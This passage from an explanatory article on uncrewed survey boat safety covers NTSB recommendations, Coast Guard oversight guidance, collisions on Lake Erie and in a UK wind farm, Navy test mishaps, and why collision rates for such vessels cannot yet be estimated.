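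The system the pilot worked within allowed the boat to hold position in a busy area with its cameras off, so a more diligent pilot would still have lacked a view of the water. The NTSB concluded that the boat effectively had no proper lookout, which seems right even on the generous assumption that a remote operator can legally keep a proper lookout.

### The six recommendations

The NTSB made two recommendations to the Coast Guard, three to NOAA and one to the manufacturer. As Swanson lists them, they are in substance:

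1. The Coast Guard should set national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, covering visibility and collision avoidance.
2. The Coast Guard should put those standards into federal regulations.
3. NOAA should require its uncrewed vessels to be visible enough to other boaters where they operate.
4. NOAA should test whether other boaters can detect them.
5. NOAA should require remote monitoring that suits each vessel's actual autonomy, its operating mode and its location.
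6. SeaTrac should redesign the SP-48 to make it easier to see, as far as practicable.

The fourth measure is the most useful of the cheap ones. NOAA could anchor a boat in typical waves, ask drivers to approach at 20 knots from different directions, and record how far away each driver was when he saw it. It could then repeat the test with a flag, a flashing light or a brighter hull. Schuler notes that the tests should use the kinds of traffic a vessel is likely to meet, which here means motorboats without AIS.

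A pole two metres high would make the SP-48 easier to see because it would stand well clear of three-foot waves. But wind would push on the pole and anything attached to it, so the boat would use more power to hold its position. A thin pole with a light is a reasonable compromise, and a horn adds almost no wind resistance.

The fifth recommendation covers supervision. Its reference to "actual" autonomy matters because a boat can be called semi-autonomous, as NOAA called this one, when all it can do on its own is hold position. A boat holding position might need only an occasional glance in an empty bay but needs a continuous watch on a boating route. The recommendation leaves NOAA to decide how many boats one person may watch and how quickly that person must respond.

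The NTSB can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. NOAA and SeaTrac could act on theirs fairly quickly, but federal regulations often take years.

### Coast Guard policy

The Coast Guard was already working on policies when the two collisions happened. According to the NTSB passage that Swanson quotes, it drafted a circular on best practices in September 2020 and had been drafting a separate instruction on autonomous and remotely controlled vessels since July 2021. The Coast Guard had issued neither document when the NTSB published its report in October 2026.

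On 1 June 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard issued a narrower document, *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations*, which advises its local officers on how to judge the risks of such vessels. It replaces an older policy on testing with human supervision. It states that it creates no binding requirements and that no specific rules exist for autonomous technology on uninspected vessels, the category that includes most small USVs.

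Owners should tell the local Captain of the Port, the Coast Guard officer responsible for safety in an area, before they begin operating. The officer may ask for:

- the location and schedule, including how close the vessel will be to traffic lanes
- the sensors aboard and the modes of control
- procedures for supervising the vessel, intervening and losing contact
- evidence of the operators' training
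- an explanation of how the vessel and its operator will comply with the COLREGs, especially on lookout, manoeuvrability and lighting

An honest answer to the question about lookout would have exposed the weakness of the Lake Erie arrangement. An officer who finds the risk too high can restrict the operation, have warnings broadcast to mariners, or set up a safety zone. A broadcast, though, would not have reached a driver whose radio no one was monitoring.

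However, the guidance does not apply to small NOAA research vessels or to government vessels that are not in commercial service. A defence law for 2026 exempts vessels up to 35 feet long that NOAA owns or charters and uses only for ocean surveys or scientific research, which almost certainly includes the 15.7-foot SP-48. The Coast Guard can still intervene when there is an immediate safety or security concern, but on Lake Erie nobody recognised one until after the collision. NOAA's own procedures are therefore the main safeguard for its small boats, which makes the three recommendations to NOAA more urgent.

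Coast Guard officials have defended local oversight. They told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that Captains of the Port had received 48 requests involving autonomous ship technology since 2024 and had the authority they needed to manage the risks. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because an officer may have the power to stop a dangerous operation and still lack a standard for deciding how visible a small boat must be. Two officers may therefore reach different answers for the same boat. National standards would help make these decisions more consistent, while leaving local officers to account for traffic and weather.

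Larger inspected ships face stricter limits. Local officers may not reduce the crew below the legal minimum, and they must ask headquarters for a recommendation on proposals to test autonomous systems. The guidance also repeats the lookout rule but does not settle whether someone on shore can comply with it.

### What the two collisions have in common

In both cases, the person assigned to watch did not act in time, and the vessel could not avoid a collision on its own in the mode it was using. The remedies differ. The Baltimore boat had collision avoidance, but it was off. Its designers could make the software limit the boat to a very low speed until someone turned the function back on or confirmed that a dedicated lookout was on duty. The Lake Erie boat had no collision avoidance, so it needed new sensors and software, or a person with a working view of the water.

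Recognising the other craft and moving or stopping would have been enough to avoid either collision. Neither vessel was in heavy seas or under a bridge, and neither situation required a difficult judgement about who should give way. The failures resemble those found in laboratory studies of long, dull watches more than the hard cases that planners handle poorly in simulation.

A collision of this kind usually requires both sides to miss each other. If the operator misses a fraction m₁ of approaching craft and the other person misses a fraction m₂, and the two are independent, the chance that both miss is

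P = m₁m₂

If the operator and the other boat's driver each have a 5% chance of missing the other's boat, the chance that both miss is 1 in 400. If a low hull raises the other driver's chance of missing to 80%, the chance that both miss rises to 1 in 25, sixteen times as high. If the operator also has no cameras and the other boat is not using AIS, the operator is almost certain to miss it, and the chance that both miss is about 80%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a boat that is hard to see needs a much better lookout of its own.

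The two collisions show that naming a supervisor is not enough. The person also needs a view of the water, a limited set of other tasks and enough time to act. The collisions don't show that human supervision usually fails, because accident reports leave out the many times an operator noticed a boat and moved away.

### A survey boat lost in a wind farm

On 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend collided with a survey USV called X18 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe, England. According to the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), Iceni Legend was 22.4 metres long, had six people aboard and was heading for a turbine. X18 was 4.58 metres long and was conducting an underwater survey. X18 sank and has not been recovered. Iceni Legend took on water through its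 damaged bow but reached port without help, and nobody was hurt.

The sky was clear, with a half-metre swell, a light wind and a low sun. Navigation is easy in these conditions, but glare can make a small hull hard to see. The investigators have considered visibility and communication between the vessels, as well as the state of regulation. They have finished the investigation but not yet published the causes. The pilot's passive monitoring on Lake Erie is not evidence that X18's operator was inattentive.

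CHIRP is a British programme that collects confidential incident reports. Its *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* very probably describes the same event, so the two reports should count as one collision. According to CHIRP's report, the crew transfer vessel was heading into bright reflected sunlight and its crew did not see the low USV, which sank immediately after the collision.

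CHIRP focuses mainly on the crewed vessel. It questions whether the crew were using radar and AIS properly, and says they should have slowed down in the glare. It also suggests that familiarity with the area and time pressure may have played a part. CHIRP's account is plausible, but it is a commentary on an anonymous report and lacks the evidence of a full investigation. On Lake Erie, by contrast, the NTSB placed most of the responsibility on how NOAA equipped and monitored the USV. The MAIB's final report should show whether the two accounts differ because the events were different or because different organisations described them.

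X18 worked in a wind farm, where the same professional crews pass every day, so its operator could have told them where it would be. CHIRP recommends that operators do this until USVs become routine. This would be much less effective on Lake Erie, where anyone with a motorboat may be on the water.

### Mishaps in US Navy tests

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents during US Navy tests. Off California that July, a drone boat stalled, and another struck its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain went into the water and was rescued. Reuters attributed the accidents to a mix of software failures and human errors.

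A stalled boat in the path of a fast one resembles the Lake Erie collision, because the stationary boat cannot move out of the way and only the other can avoid a collision. The towing accident involved a different hazard. People near a USV may believe it is inactive when its motors can still respond to a command, so a crew needs a way to cut power to the motors before attaching a line.

Navy tests are a poor guide to ordinary survey work. Testers run new software at high speed to find its faults, so their accident rate would overstate the risk for a mature vessel on a slow route. But test teams often have support boats and engineers nearby, which most commercial operators do not have.

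### Why nobody can calculate an accident rate yet

An accident rate for USVs cannot be calculated because there are no available figures for either the number of accidents or the time, distance or number of encounters in which they could have happened.

The count of accidents is incomplete. The collisions in Baltimore, on Lake Erie and in the wind farm became known because each involved somebody else's boat. If a survey boat hits a log on a remote river, the only record may be in the company's repair files. Near misses are even harder to count, because the other boat's driver may never realise how close the two boats came. Investigations are also slow. The NTSB's findings came more than two years after the Lake Erie collision, and the MAIB had yet to publish its full report a year after the loss of X18.

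The larger gap is the lack of data on operating hours. The 48 requests that Coast Guard officials mentioned to GAO cannot replace that data, since one request might cover a single afternoon or a whole season with several vessels, and many small boats may operate without any request. If comparable USVs spent 100,000 hours at sea during the period of the three collisions, the rate would be 3 per 100,000 hours, but it would be only 0.3 per 100,000 hours if they spent a million.

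Even if the exact number of hours were known, the collision rate would be uncertain because only three collisions were observed. If collisions occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over the same period runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the highest plausible rate is about 14 times the lowest.

Successful voyages have the same problem. When a vessel has no collisions in T hours, the 95% upper limit on its collision rate is about

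3/T

If PIONEER's 100 hours included no collision, they rule out only a collision rate above one in 33 hours. If the six Saildrones had each spent 200 days at sea without a collision, they would have logged 28,800 hours, and the upper limit on the rate would be one in 9,600 hours. Even that record, impressive for a single season, would allow nearly one collision per vessel for every year at sea.

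A fair comparison with crewed boats would use vessels of similar size doing the same work in the same traffic, and would count injuries separately from damage. A company can lose a USV without endangering a crew, but people on other boats face the same risk as before, and perhaps more if the USV is hard to see.

In its guidance, the U.S. Coast Guard encourages owners who test autonomous systems on inspected ships to record hours of use, alarms and maintenance. This is a good start, but the guidance is voluntary, includes no request to publish the records, and does not specifically mention interventions or encounters with other vessels. Extending it to small USVs and adding interventions and encounters would take little work, because the control software can log most of them automatically.

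A fleet would have to run for about 300,000 hours without a collision to show with 95% confidence that collisions happen less than once in 100,000 hours. That is equivalent to 34 vessels at sea for a full year.
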